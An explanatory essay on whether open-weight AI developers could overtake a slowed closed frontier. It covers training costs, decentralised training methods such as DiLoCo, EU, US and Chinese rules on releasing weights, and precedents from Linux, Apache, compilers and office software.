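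Ai2's new cluster of Nvidia B300 chips came online in May 2026. The award's $30 million a year would rent about 1,700 older H800 chips around the clock at $2 an hour. But Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) estimates that exploratory work can take up 82% of a training effort. Even if Ai2 spent nothing on staff, that would leave $27 million of the award for final runs over five years, roughly the cost of one base run at the lower end of the estimates for K3.

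Ai2 argues that its money goes further because it publishes its data, methods and intermediate results, which saves other laboratories from repeating the experiments. Such sharing would matter more after a stop, when open developers could no longer see which of the leading laboratories' ideas had worked.

Switzerland has already paid for a fairly large training run. The universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the national supercomputing centre released the Apertus models in September 2025. They trained the larger one, which has 70 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens with up to 4,096 Nvidia GH200 chips. By the usual rule of thumb, its training took 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, slightly more than Kimi K2.5's.

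Moonshot's K2.5 is still a far stronger model than Apertus. Apertus uses all its parameters for every token, which is less efficient than K2.5's design of many small experts, only some of which process each token. Its developers didn't use reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning, and they excluded text from websites that had opted out of AI training. The Swiss could afford the computing for a strong open model, but they didn't have Moonshot's research programme.

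Europe has larger machines. JUPITER, a public supercomputer in Jülich, Germany, has about 24,000 GH200 chips. At 25% utilisation, the whole machine could perform this many operations in 100 days:

24,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.25 × 8.64 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 5 × 10²⁵

That is more than the estimates for K3's base run and about a tenth of Grok 4's compute. But JUPITER also serves climate scientists, physicists and many others, who would have to give up their time on it for more than three months.

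In the United States, Lambert launched the ATOM Project in August 2025 to argue for more investment in open models, and it called for American laboratories with at least 10,000 leading chips. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimated that Anthropic's New Carlisle site had the equivalent of about 300,000 Nvidia H100s that December. A laboratory of the size ATOM proposed could follow the frontier closely but would struggle to lead. The European Union's 2025 plan for "gigafactories" with around 100,000 chips each comes closer to frontier scale, though many companies and researchers would share them.

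### How DiLoCo cuts communication

The other option is to spread one training run over many sites. Normally, each group of chips holds a copy of the model and processes different text. After every step, the groups exchange and average their gradients, the numbers used to update the model's weights. Data centres have links of hundreds of gigabits per second, while ordinary internet connections are about a thousand times slower.

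Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, introduced a method that makes these exchanges rare. Each round has four steps:

1. Every site starts with the same weights, θ(old).
2. Each site trains its copy on its own data for H steps without contacting the others, and ends with weights θᵢ.
3. The sites compare their new weights with the old ones and average the differences.
4. A second optimiser uses the average to update the shared weights, and the next round begins.

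In its simplest form, with α as the size of the update, the exchange is

Δ = average of (θ(old) − θᵢ)

θ(new) = θ(old) − α × Δ

The full method also carries over part of the previous rounds' direction, which worked better in the experiments than applying each average alone.

With eight sites and H = 500, a 150-million-parameter model reached a perplexity of 15.02, compared with 15.30 for ordinary training on the same amount of data. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Each added site helped less. When each site had a different kind of text, going from 16 to 64 sites quadrupled the compute without improving the result.

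INTELLECT-1, a model from Prime Intellect with 10 billion parameters, shows what the method saves. Sending one 32-bit number per parameter takes 40 gigabytes, or nearly 11 minutes at 500 megabits per second. Each training step took only about 23 seconds, so exchanging gradients after every step would have left the chips idle most of the time. Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report*, describe exchanging eight-bit numbers every 100 steps instead:

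ordinary training: 100 × 40 GB = 4,000 GB

INTELLECT-1: 1 × 10 GB = 10 GB

That is 400 times less data. The machines worked alone for about 38 minutes, then spent one to seven minutes on the exchange.

### The largest runs so far

The table compares five pooled runs with two models trained in ordinary data centres. The compute figures come from the rule of thumb, and *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports the scores on MMLU, the general-knowledge test. LLM360's K2 is unrelated to Moonshot's model of the same name.

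| Model | Training | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Pooled | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 32.7% |
| Consilience (early version) | Pooled | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B | Pooled | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 67.1% |
| Pluralis-8B | Pooled | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10²² | – |
| Orion-100B | Pooled, test only | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 7 × 10²⁰ | – |
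| LLM360 K2 | Data centre | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.5 × 10²³ | 65.5% |
| LLaMA-2-70B | Data centre | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²³ | 65.6% |

Consilience, from Nous Research's Psyche network, did no better than guessing on MMLU, which offers four possible answers to each question. Covenant-72B was the first model trained on pooled computers to match large data-centre models on this test. It did worse than LLaMA-2-70B on some other tests, such as the common-sense test WinoGrande (75.9% against 80.4%). LLaMA-2 also dates from 2023, and Covenant's developers had better public training data. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, wrote that people would have been pleased to use Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024.

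Covenant's run was open to anyone with eight Nvidia B200 chips. At least 70 participants joined over time, with up to 20 contributing to each round. Each round had 20 minutes of training and about 70 seconds of communication. Participants sent only their largest changes to the model, at two bits each, which shrank the data more than 146-fold. Because strangers might cheat, a program tested whether their updates made the model better. It also checked whether each update helped more on the participant's assigned text than on other text, which exposed people who copied someone else's work.

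The Bittensor network, which hosted the run, rewards contributors through a blockchain. According to BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026), Covenant's team later left the network, and its successors there planned a trillion-parameter model. The model they have published, Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, has 10 billion parameters, a hundredth of the planned number.

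### Bandwidth, memory and unreliable machines

Bandwidth is no longer the main obstacle to training across distant sites. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. In tests with Google's Gemma 4 models, the method averaged 64.1% on benchmarks, against 64.4% for ordinary training. A few public computing centres could plausibly arrange links of that speed. Closed laboratories can use the method too, so it doesn't favour open developers.

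Memory is a harder limit for DiLoCo, because every site has to hold the whole model. Eight B200s have about 1.5 terabytes of memory. K3's weights alone would take 2.8 terabytes at one byte each, and training needs several times that much. A run of that size would exclude even most of Covenant's participants.

Pluralis avoids this limit by splitting the model across machines. It divided Pluralis-8B's layers into seven stages, with each machine holding only one (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026, *Agora*). The machines have to pass data between stages constantly, so Pluralis compressed that data about a hundredfold. Machines training a larger model spend relatively less time waiting for data, because doubling a model's width doubles the data that crosses between stages but quadruples the computation in each layer.

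The Pluralis run used 330 machines over 40 days, mostly with consumer graphics chips. The system handled machines joining 669 times and leaving 607 times, and got 63% as much training from its pooled compute as an H100 data centre would have. In smaller tests, training suffered only when fewer than about 85% of the machines took part in the averaging, so unreliable machines seem to be a manageable problem.

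Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, reports a much larger split model, trained on 48 single A100 chips in five American data centres. Training ran at about 65% of data-centre speed, but the developers stopped after two days because of the cost. At 9,000 tokens a second, training on a trillion tokens would have taken three and a half years.

Splitting a training run across a very large number of sites would also waste compute. Epoch AI calculates that going from one site to eight with DiLoCo is equivalent to cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. If that pattern continued, a run across 10,000 sites would need six times as much compute as a run in one data centre to get the same result.

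### Who would pay for a pooled run

Pooling computers spreads the cost of a training run over many people but doesn't reduce it. Cruz puts the price of each of Covenant's eight-chip machines at about $50 an hour. Covenant's batch sizes and timings imply about 80 days of training with an average of 17 machines contributing, or roughly $1.6 million. At the same cost per operation, a base run of K3's probable size would cost $30 to $95 million, somewhat more than the estimate for training in a data centre.

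Older chips don't clearly solve this. Cruz stresses that one full copy of Orion ran on 16 A100s for $20 an hour, less than half the price of a Covenant machine. But those 16 chips have less than a third of the peak speed of eight B200s, so each operation costs more. Chips that would otherwise sit idle could be much cheaper if their owners were willing to lend them.

Epoch AI found that the compute in the largest pooled runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while frontier runs had grown fivefold. In December 2025 the gap was about a thousandfold. If both rates continued, pooled runs would catch up after

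ln 1,000 / ln (20 / 5) ≈ 5 years

Epoch AI estimates that pooled training would take five and a half years to catch up with the closed frontier. If the frontier stopped growing, closing a 1,000-fold gap at 20-fold growth a year would take 2.3 years (ln 1,000 / ln 20). That would be fast enough to matter in a long slowdown, but pooled training has probably already fallen behind that growth rate. Twenty times Consilience's compute would be about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Covenant-72B used less than a tenth of that, and no larger pooled run appears to have finished since.

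Epoch AI looked at earlier projects to judge how far such networks could grow. At its peak, Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers for protein research, was fast enough for a training run of about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, which is within the estimates for K3. Bitcoin's network, with equipment worth about $30 billion, corresponds to enough AI hardware for a run of 3 × 10²⁷ operations. Epoch AI concluded that pooled training was technically feasible at the frontier but unlikely to gather enough compute this decade.

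The Bitcoin comparison depends on participants getting paid, and paying them may conflict with publishing the weights. Pluralis wants to keep a model's weights inside the network, so that no participant can extract them and contributors can earn money from the model's use. Such a model would belong to many people but would not be open-weight.

### Why reinforcement learning spreads more easily

Reinforcement learning suits scattered machines better than base training does because most of the work is generating answers. Each machine can attempt its own problems without waiting for the others, then send back text instead of billions of gradients. If a machine disconnects, the run loses only a few answers.

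Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) used pooled computers to further train Alibaba's QwQ-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, and reported in *INTELLECT-2* that the result improved on the original. Outside contributors generated answers, some on consumer chips, while trusted central machines updated the weights. A program checked that contributors had used the right model, which could be up to 100 times faster than generating the answers. According to Epoch AI, more than 800 machines took part, and generating the answers took about four times as much computing as updating the weights. Contributors could use slightly outdated weights, so they kept generating answers while the central machines sent out new versions.

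Model size still limits who can help with training. At 200 megabits per second, a new copy of INTELLECT-2, stored at two bytes per parameter, takes about 43 minutes to download. A copy of K3 at one byte per parameter would take 31 hours, and a home computer couldn't run it anyway. Over a link of 5 gigabits per second, K3 would download in about 75 minutes. A group of universities or public computing centres could therefore post-train a model like K3 together, while volunteers at home could help only with much smaller models.

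Prime Intellect went back to a single cluster to train INTELLECT-3, which is larger than its earlier models. Pooling is useful mainly to people who can't get enough chips in one place. *Communication-Efficient LLM Adaptation over Decentralized GPU Meshes* (2026) reports that compression made fine-tuning and further training of open-weight models more than 40 times faster over slow network connections, with no loss of quality. After a stop, scattered groups could use such methods to keep improving the base models already in circulation, but a new base model at the frontier would still need a government or a rich company.

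## How laws and export rules treat open weights

Governments could slow open-weight development at four points: when a developer trains a model, when it first releases the weights, when companies host the model for customers, and when people use it. The laws in force in Europe and the United States mostly concern release, and they require documents, tests and reports. None caps the size of a training run, so none would by itself stop an open developer from passing a slowed closed frontier.

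An invented case shows what each rule would do. Suppose a start-up in Beijing trains an open-weight model called Lantern. It has 3 trillion parameters, 100 billion of them active per token, and its base run covers 30 trillion tokens:

6 × 10¹¹ × 3 × 10¹³ = 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations

Post-training brings Lantern's total training compute to 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The start-up that makes it earned $400 million last year. It posts the weights on Hugging Face under a licence that is free except for products with more than 100 million monthly users, which need a separate agreement. A machine-parts supplier in Ohio downloads Lantern, fine-tunes it on its catalogue and uses it to answer customers' emails.

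### The European Union's threshold

The EU's AI Act applies to developers anywhere in the world who put a general-purpose model on the EU market, even for free. Under the European Commission's guidelines (2025), this includes uploading a model to a public repository for download in the EU. The legal duties fall on the developer, not the repository, so the Beijing start-up has to comply as soon as Europeans can download its model, Lantern.

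*Article 53* of the EU's AI Act requires developers to keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the first two duties, and those outside the EU also don't need a representative there. Open-source developers must still adopt a copyright policy and publish the summary, because published weights reveal little about the training data.

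Lantern's licence would disqualify it from this exemption. The Commission doesn't count a licence as open-source if it requires extra permission above a certain number of users or limits the model to non-commercial work. The Commission does accept optional paid support and proportionate safety restrictions.

A better licence wouldn't exempt Lantern, because training it also took too much compute. The European Commission's *Article 51* presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has "high impact capabilities", which puts it in the systemic-risk category. Open-source models in that category lose the exemption. Their developers must notify the Commission, test the models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks.

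Among current open models, Kimi K2.5 is below the systemic-risk threshold, Kimi K3 is probably above it, and Amazon's Ergo could be on either side. An open model strong enough to replace a frozen closed frontier would very likely be above it, unless training became much more efficient. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, or change the threshold.

These duties mostly don't apply to companies that improve someone else's model. The Commission applies them roughly when the modification took more than a third of the original training compute. For Lantern, that threshold would be 7.3 × 10²⁴ operations, or about $16 million of computing at the H800 prices used earlier. The Ohio supplier's fine-tuning would cost a tiny fraction of that. Cursor's Composer 2.5 may exceed the threshold, but few other projects come close.

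New models have had to meet these requirements since 2 August 2025, and older ones have until 2 August 2027. The Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum would be €15 million for the Beijing start-up and nearly $2 billion for a company with revenue like Anthropic's. In serious cases the Commission can also tell a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

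A start-up with no European assets might ignore a fine, although it would struggle to do business in Europe. It could also exclude the EU from its licence. A European company that built a product on Lantern anyway would take on the developer's duties.

### California and New York

Two American states have similar laws with a higher threshold. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) and New York's RAISE Act both apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. An earlier version of the New York law also had a $100 million cost test, but the final version follows California's on which models it covers, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

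Lantern's training used just over a fifth of the 10²⁶-operation threshold, so neither law covers it. The start-up would have to train it on about 167 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. A model that used all 3 trillion parameters for every token would reach it with fewer than 6 trillion tokens. Developers can therefore build very large sparse models without coming under either law.

California's law counts the compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning along with that of the original training run. A developer that improved its own base model, as Moonshot did with K3.1 Pro, would have to count both stages. But the law defines a frontier developer by the compute it used itself, so a company that post-trained downloaded weights could probably leave out the original run.

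The heaviest duties also depend on revenue. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that both states reserve them for developers with more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding year. Amazon, Meta and Nvidia easily exceed that, but the Beijing start-up doesn't. Even if its next model passed 10²⁶ operations, it would have only the lighter duties, such as publishing basic information about the model and reporting serious incidents. Penalties reach $1 million per violation in California and $3 million for repeat violations in New York.

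Neither state exempts open weights. California treats making a model available for others to use, modify or copy as deployment, so publishing the weights triggers the same reporting requirements as offering the model through an API. In practice, the revenue test helps open-weight start-ups because they earn less than closed labs, but it would help a small closed developer just as much.

New York's law applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. A larger version of Lantern could come under the law if New Yorkers used it, wherever its developer was, but the Ohio supplier's private copy would not.

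### American export rules

The US Export Administration Regulations cover civilian technology with possible military uses. With a few exceptions, including some encryption software, they don't apply to technology or software that its owner has published without restricting further distribution. Posting something on a public website counts as publishing it, so an American developer can put a model's weights on Hugging Face without an export licence.

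The Biden administration kept that principle when it wrote the AI diffusion rule in January 2025. The rule would have required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It exempted open-weight models and any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one, since controlling those closed models would achieve little if anyone could download something better. Better open models would therefore have left fewer closed models subject to control. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule.

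These controls would not have applied to Lantern anyway, because export rules cover technology leaving the United States, and a download from Beijing to Ohio brings technology in. If the supplier published its fine-tuned version, the exclusion for published technology would cover that too.

Chip controls are different because they affect whether the start-up can train its next model. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (Tang, 2026) reports on a US rule of 16 November that took effect at once. The rule requires overseas data centres that serve companies in China and several other countries to identify their end users. It also adds licensing requirements for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the government considers likely routes for diversion.

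If the start-up had trained Lantern on rented chips in Malaysia, it might now lose access to them, but it and the supplier in Ohio would still have the finished weights. Chip controls come closest of any American rules in force to slowing Chinese open developers. Their effect depends on how well officials can trace chips and who rents them, and they don't cover Chinese-made chips.

### China's draft export controls

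China could restrict open releases by its own developers. On 16 October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some related to models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not foreigners' access through websites, apps or APIs. It exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports.

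Lantern is already public, so the draft would not affect the Ohio copy. But if the start-up's next model used a listed technology that nobody had published, the start-up might need a licence before posting the weights. American law requires no such licence to publish weights. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that, until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

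Beijing has reasons to grant those licences. A joint report led by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) notes that China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". It also mentions reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Under the draft, the government could approve most releases and still hold back a model that took the lead. Holding that model back would stop open-weight publication at the frontier without stopping Chinese development.

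### Plans to restrict Chinese models in the United States

The Trump administration has repeatedly considered restricting Chinese open models but so far has not banned them. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) describes four plans from 2025. Officials considered putting several laboratories on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, and publishing a security advisory. They also considered making American hosts guarantee the security of Chinese models and accept liability for breaches, and they drafted supply-chain rules. Colleagues who worried about stifling innovation blocked all four plans, but some of those colleagues have since left.

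Kimi K3 revived the idea of sanctions and Entity List designations in July 2026, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both would be "on the table", Lawfare reported. An interagency panel had already approved listing DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026).

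Adding the Beijing start-up to the Entity List would probably do less than supporters hope. The list mainly restricts what Americans can supply to a company, and downloading a company's model supplies it with nothing. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, is already on the list, yet its GLM-5.3 has circulated freely. If listed, the start-up could lose chips, partners and American customers, but the supplier in Ohio could probably go on using Lantern. An order that made hosts liable would push Lantern off American cloud services, but it wouldn't affect a company that ran the model on its own machines.

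Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the administration's testing framework lets companies voluntarily submit closed models to the government before release and explicitly doesn't restrict open models after release. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the administration seemed to fear a closed AI oligopoly more than Chinese competition.

By November officials were considering a milder measure. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) describes a plan to make companies such as Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service, disclose on their websites that they use Chinese AI. The aim is to discourage the use of Chinese models without a ban that would anger industry or Beijing. The Ohio supplier might have to add such a disclosure to its website.

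### Bills in Congress

In *AI #179 Part 2*, Zvi describes two bills, introduced in Congress around the end of July, that would go further. The FRONTIER Act would turn the California and New York approach into federal law, override state rules and create an emergency shutdown authority. Its full licensing scheme would apply only to developers with very large revenue and AI spending. The AI Kill Switch Act would require large providers to be able to shut off a model or cut off customers in a crisis, with fines of around $20 million a day.

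*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes two proposals about government purchases, neither of which had become law by mid-October. The China FIREWALL Act would bar federal agencies from using models from "foreign entities of concern" or buying software that relies on such models. Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill would bar the Department of Defense from using models from ten named Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. It would also cover models that others derive from those companies' models by fine-tuning, distillation or merging.

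In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the most drastic measure, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal AI department, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026).

| Proposal | Main point of control | Effect on Lantern |
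|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Release, with licensing for the largest developers | Little, because the start-up is too small for the licensing scheme |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Hosting | None on the Ohio copy, which has no remote switch |
| China FIREWALL Act | Government use | The supplier could not sell software built on Lantern to federal agencies |
| Defence bill, section 1651 | Military use | The same for the Pentagon, including fine-tuned versions, if the ban covers the start-up |
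| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Training | None on training in Beijing, though American rivals would have to stop |

Of these, only the superintelligence bill would clearly slow the frontier. Its ban is based on capability, so American open developers would have to stop along with closed ones. Chinese developers would carry on, and their share of the leading open-weight models would grow even larger.

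### The industry letter and Amodei's reply

By Willison's count, 235 companies, including Microsoft, signed the July letter in defence of open weights. Besides opposing a ban, they want the government to give start-ups and researchers more computing power and to invest in shared datasets and testing tools. They argue that open models create competition and let customers keep control of their data. They also say that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that outside researchers can find flaws in open models that a company with a closed model might miss.

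Many of the letter's signatories would profit from cheap models. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* summarises a New York Times account in which OpenAI and Anthropic pressed for restrictions on Chinese rivals. Executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta feared that the two companies would lock in their market position, and organised a response. OpenAI later signed the letter too.

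In his reply for Anthropic, Amodei agrees with much of the letter but doubts that wide access always favours defenders. His main example is biology, where a capable model might help someone make a dangerous virus quickly while a vaccine or treatment took years. He proposes settling the question with safety tests, from which weaker models would be exempt. He also argues that a ban on business use would fail because criminals and hostile governments would ignore it.

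This argument holds for the Ohio supplier. Banning the supplier from using Lantern would protect American AI companies from competition and do almost nothing about cyberattacks. Mandatory testing would address the danger more directly, but the US government can't force a laboratory in Beijing to take part. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global and would need the Chinese government's agreement. He thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons may be possible, because China also has an interest in preventing them.

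### Whether open models should be exempt

An exemption is easiest to justify for paperwork and for duties that a publisher of weights can't fulfil. A university that publishes a small model has already disclosed much of what a regulator would ask for, and it can't switch off other people's copies. Advocates of open models also fear that regulators could later lower a threshold or widen a definition until publishing became illegal in practice. The Commission's power to amend the 10²⁵ threshold gives this fear some basis, although the Act links changes to technical progress.

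Open-weight models are harder to exempt from testing before release, because their developers can address dangerous abilities only before publication. A closed developer that discovers one after launch can still add filters, ban users or withdraw the model. The House committee says that anyone can strip the safeguards from GLM-5.3 with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. Zvi argues that no bill can both let people publish any model they like and deal with catastrophic risks, and that narrow point seems right.

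Whether a slowdown should exempt open-weight models depends on who takes part. If the United States acted alone, covering open models would stop Amazon and Meta from publishing stronger ones, but not China's Moonshot, so an exemption might give up little of the time gained. If the United States and China both limited training, an exemption would defeat the agreement, because any company could escape the limit by promising to publish its weights.

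### Why nobody can recall published weights

At one byte per parameter, Lantern takes up 3 terabytes, which the Ohio supplier could download in under seven hours over a gigabit connection. After that, the supplier can run the model without contacting Beijing or Hugging Face. The start-up can delete its page and revoke its licence, and a court can order the supplier to stop using the model, but these steps don't erase copies whose owners are unknown or outside the court's reach.

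Even a very efficient search would probably miss some. If 1,000 people hold copies and the authorities have an independent 99% chance of finding and deleting each one, the chance of eliminating them all is

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004

or about 1 in 23,000. Anyone with a surviving copy could then share it again. Websites can block exact copies by their digital fingerprints, but fine-tuning or compressing a model changes its files. The House committee compares Chinese models with the Huawei and ZTE equipment that Congress funded a $5 billion programme to replace. Officials could at least find that equipment on a mast. A renamed model inside another company's software is much harder to trace.

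Rules on hosting and use can still matter. Most companies obey the law, and few can run a 3-trillion-parameter model cheaply on their own machines. If American cloud services dropped Lantern, many customers would switch to something else. The start-up would also have less money for its next model if it could no longer sell access to its own servers in the United States.

The effect would be slow and uncertain, since investors or the Chinese government could make up the loss. To stop a successor to Lantern from being trained, a government would have to restrict the chips used to train it or act against its developer, and only Beijing has direct authority over the developer.

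## What open-source software history shows

Current laws would let open-weight developers overtake closed laboratories that slowed down. People who expect this often cite open-source software as a precedent. Mark Zuckerberg argued in a 2024 essay that AI would develop the way operating systems did, when open-source Linux displaced closed versions of Unix. Lambert recommends the essay as one of the clearest explanations of why Meta publishes models.

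The wider record is mixed. *Open and Closed* (2026), from RedMonk, an analyst firm that studies software developers, lists operating systems, virtualisation and mobile software as fields where closed products led and open ones followed. Open projects usually led in web servers, programming languages, containers and big data. RedMonk places AI models among the fields where closed products led.

Most of the evidence from software concerns market share, which a product can win by being free and good enough. Replacing the AI frontier would take better models, so market share is only indirect evidence.

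### Linux and proprietary Unix

Linus Torvalds, a student in Helsinki, started Linux in 1991 as an imitation of Unix, which Bell Laboratories had developed about twenty years earlier. Unix was by then a mature design, and IBM, Sun and Hewlett-Packard sold closed versions of it.

The TOP500, a twice-yearly list of the world's fastest supercomputers, gives the best record of what followed. Unix once ran 96% of the machines on the list (Hemsoth, 2013, *Linux Foundation Maps Top500 Run*). Linux first appeared there in 1998 and took the lead for good by 2004, 13 years after Torvalds began. In November 2007, Linux ran 426 of the 500 machines, Unix ran 30 and Windows ran six (Linux Magazine, *Top 500*). The last two machines not running Linux, both Chinese and running IBM's version of Unix, dropped off the list in November 2017 (Slashdot, 2017, *All 500 of the World's Top 500 Supercomputers Are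 Running Linux*).

Linux was cheap, and researchers could adapt it to unusual machines. The Linux Foundation's *20 Years of Top500 Data Show Linux's Role in Supercomputing Breakthroughs* explains that Unix did well when supercomputers were built from many identical processors, but declined once designers began to mix different kinds of chip. The foundation also calls Linux the "single driving force" behind the Top500 list's disproportionate growth in computing power, but it promotes Linux, and the same article attributes the rise in speed mainly to the chips. TechCentral.ie's *Linux dominates supercomputing* (2017) adds that the closed versions of Unix were fragmented and depended on their sellers' own processors.

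Linux beat a divided group of companies defending an old product. Its success is a poor guide to how open-weight developers would fare against Anthropic, OpenAI and Google working at full speed, but a somewhat better guide to how they would fare against leaders that had stopped advancing.

Linux succeeded on phones but did not displace Windows on personal computers. *The Simple Economics of Open Source* (Lerner and Tirole, 2000) reported that Linux had between 7 and 21 million users and that many observers saw it as a leading potential challenger to Windows in the personal computer market. Linux is also the core of Google's Android, which became the internet's most widely used operating system in 2017, according to the Linux Foundation's *Linux Runs All of the World's Fastest Supercomputers* (2017).

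### Apache and Microsoft's web server

The Apache web server, a program that sends pages to people's browsers, came out before Microsoft's, so it never had to catch up. In early 1995 the most popular web server came from the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) at the University of Illinois, which had put the code in the public domain. Its development had stalled after its author, Rob McCool, left in mid-1994, according to the Apache Software Foundation's *About Apache*. Eight people who ran websites gathered the fixes that they and others had written and released them as Apache in April 1995. By August they had moved to a new modular design.

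Brian Behlendorf, one of Apache's founders, later called the project "an act of self-preservation", according to Cybercultural's *1995*. Apache passed the NCSA program in less than a year. Microsoft released its competing server, Internet Information Services (IIS), in 1996, according to Linux Pro Magazine's *Apache Loses Market Shares to Microsofts IIS*.

Apache is an encouraging precedent for developers who want to carry on after a leader stalls, but the Apache group started with the leader's source code. A closed laboratory that stopped would leave its rivals no weights or code to work on. Apache is better evidence about what would happen if Moonshot stopped, since other developers could carry on from K3.1 Pro.

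Apache's later lead depended on what the survey company Netcraft counted. The table draws on Netcraft's Web Server Surveys from November 2005, November 2017 and July 2026.

| Date | Measure | Apache | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2005 | Active sites | 69.4% | 24.3% |
| November 2017 | All sites | 24.4% | 36.8% |
| July 2026 | Computers serving websites | 18.8% | 5.7% |

Netcraft's *May 2017 Web Server Survey* (2017) reported that Microsoft had 49.1% of all sites, its highest share ever. By November it had lost more than 190 million sites at a single hosting company. Apache still led that month among active sites, a measure that favours sites with content of their own. Netcraft also couldn't count servers behind company firewalls. Lerner and Tirole cite a survey from the summer of 1996 that included those servers and put open programs at only 7% of installations, although Netcraft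 had put Apache alone at 31% that April.

Cloudflare, a company that delivers web traffic for its customers, now serves 23.5% of active sites, ahead of the open-source servers nginx (14.5%) and Apache (12.1%). Cloudflare originally built its software around nginx and then moved towards in-house technology, according to Netcraft's *February 2021 Web Server Survey* (2021). An AI company could likewise start from a rival's open weights and keep its own improvements private.

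Volunteers did the early work on the Apache web server. *A Case Study of Open Source Software Development* (Mockus, Fielding and Herbsleb, 2000) reports that none of the core developers could regularly give the project large blocks of time. But most of them needed a good web server for their jobs, and by 2000 many new contributors worked on Apache as part of their paid duties.

### Compilers

A compiler translates a programmer's code into instructions a chip can carry out. Richard Stallman released the compiler GCC in 1987 as part of GNU, his project to write a free replacement for Unix. According to Lerner and Tirole, his campaign for free software arose partly from frustration with Xerox, which wouldn't give him the source code he needed to improve a printer program. GCC did the same job as existing compilers with newly written code. Customers later paid companies such as Cygnus Solutions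 to adapt GCC to new chips, and this work funded much of its development.

LLVM was less of a copy. Chris Lattner and Vikram Adve began it in 2000 as a research project at the University of Illinois and designed it as a set of parts that others could reuse in their own compilers. Apple hired Lattner in 2005 and financed much of the early work on Clang, the part that reads C and C++ code.

No survey tracks compiler use the way Netcraft tracks web servers, so the best evidence of leadership is what competing sellers did. Intel long sold a compiler with its own proprietary optimiser, the part that makes programs run faster. In August 2021 it announced that it had fully adopted the open-source LLVM in its C and C++ compilers (UXL Foundation, *Intel Completes LLVM Adoption*, 2021). Intel dropped the old compiler from its software packages in late 2023.

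Intel strongly wants fast code for its own chips, so it presumably thought LLVM was at least as good a foundation as its own compiler. Cost mattered too, since Intel's stated reasons included better use of resources and faster development. Of the four cases, this one best supports the view that an open project can lead on quality, but Intel made the switch only after about two decades of LLVM development.

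### Office software

OpenOffice began as StarOffice, a commercial rival to Microsoft Office made by a German company. Sun bought the company in 1999, published the code the next year and paid for most of the later development. OpenOffice never took the lead, and Dr. Dobb's, a magazine for programmers, observed that it had been around for years with "no significant traction against Microsoft Office".

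The magazine contrasted it with the open-source browser Firefox, which gained users by making browsing better while Microsoft's Internet Explorer stagnated. Firefox grew out of Mozilla, the browser code that Netscape published in 1998. Lerner and Tirole counted only about two dozen postings by outside developers in Mozilla's early period. That slow start didn't prevent Firefox from succeeding once the market leader stopped improving, although Google's Chrome was the browser that eventually overtook Internet Explorer.

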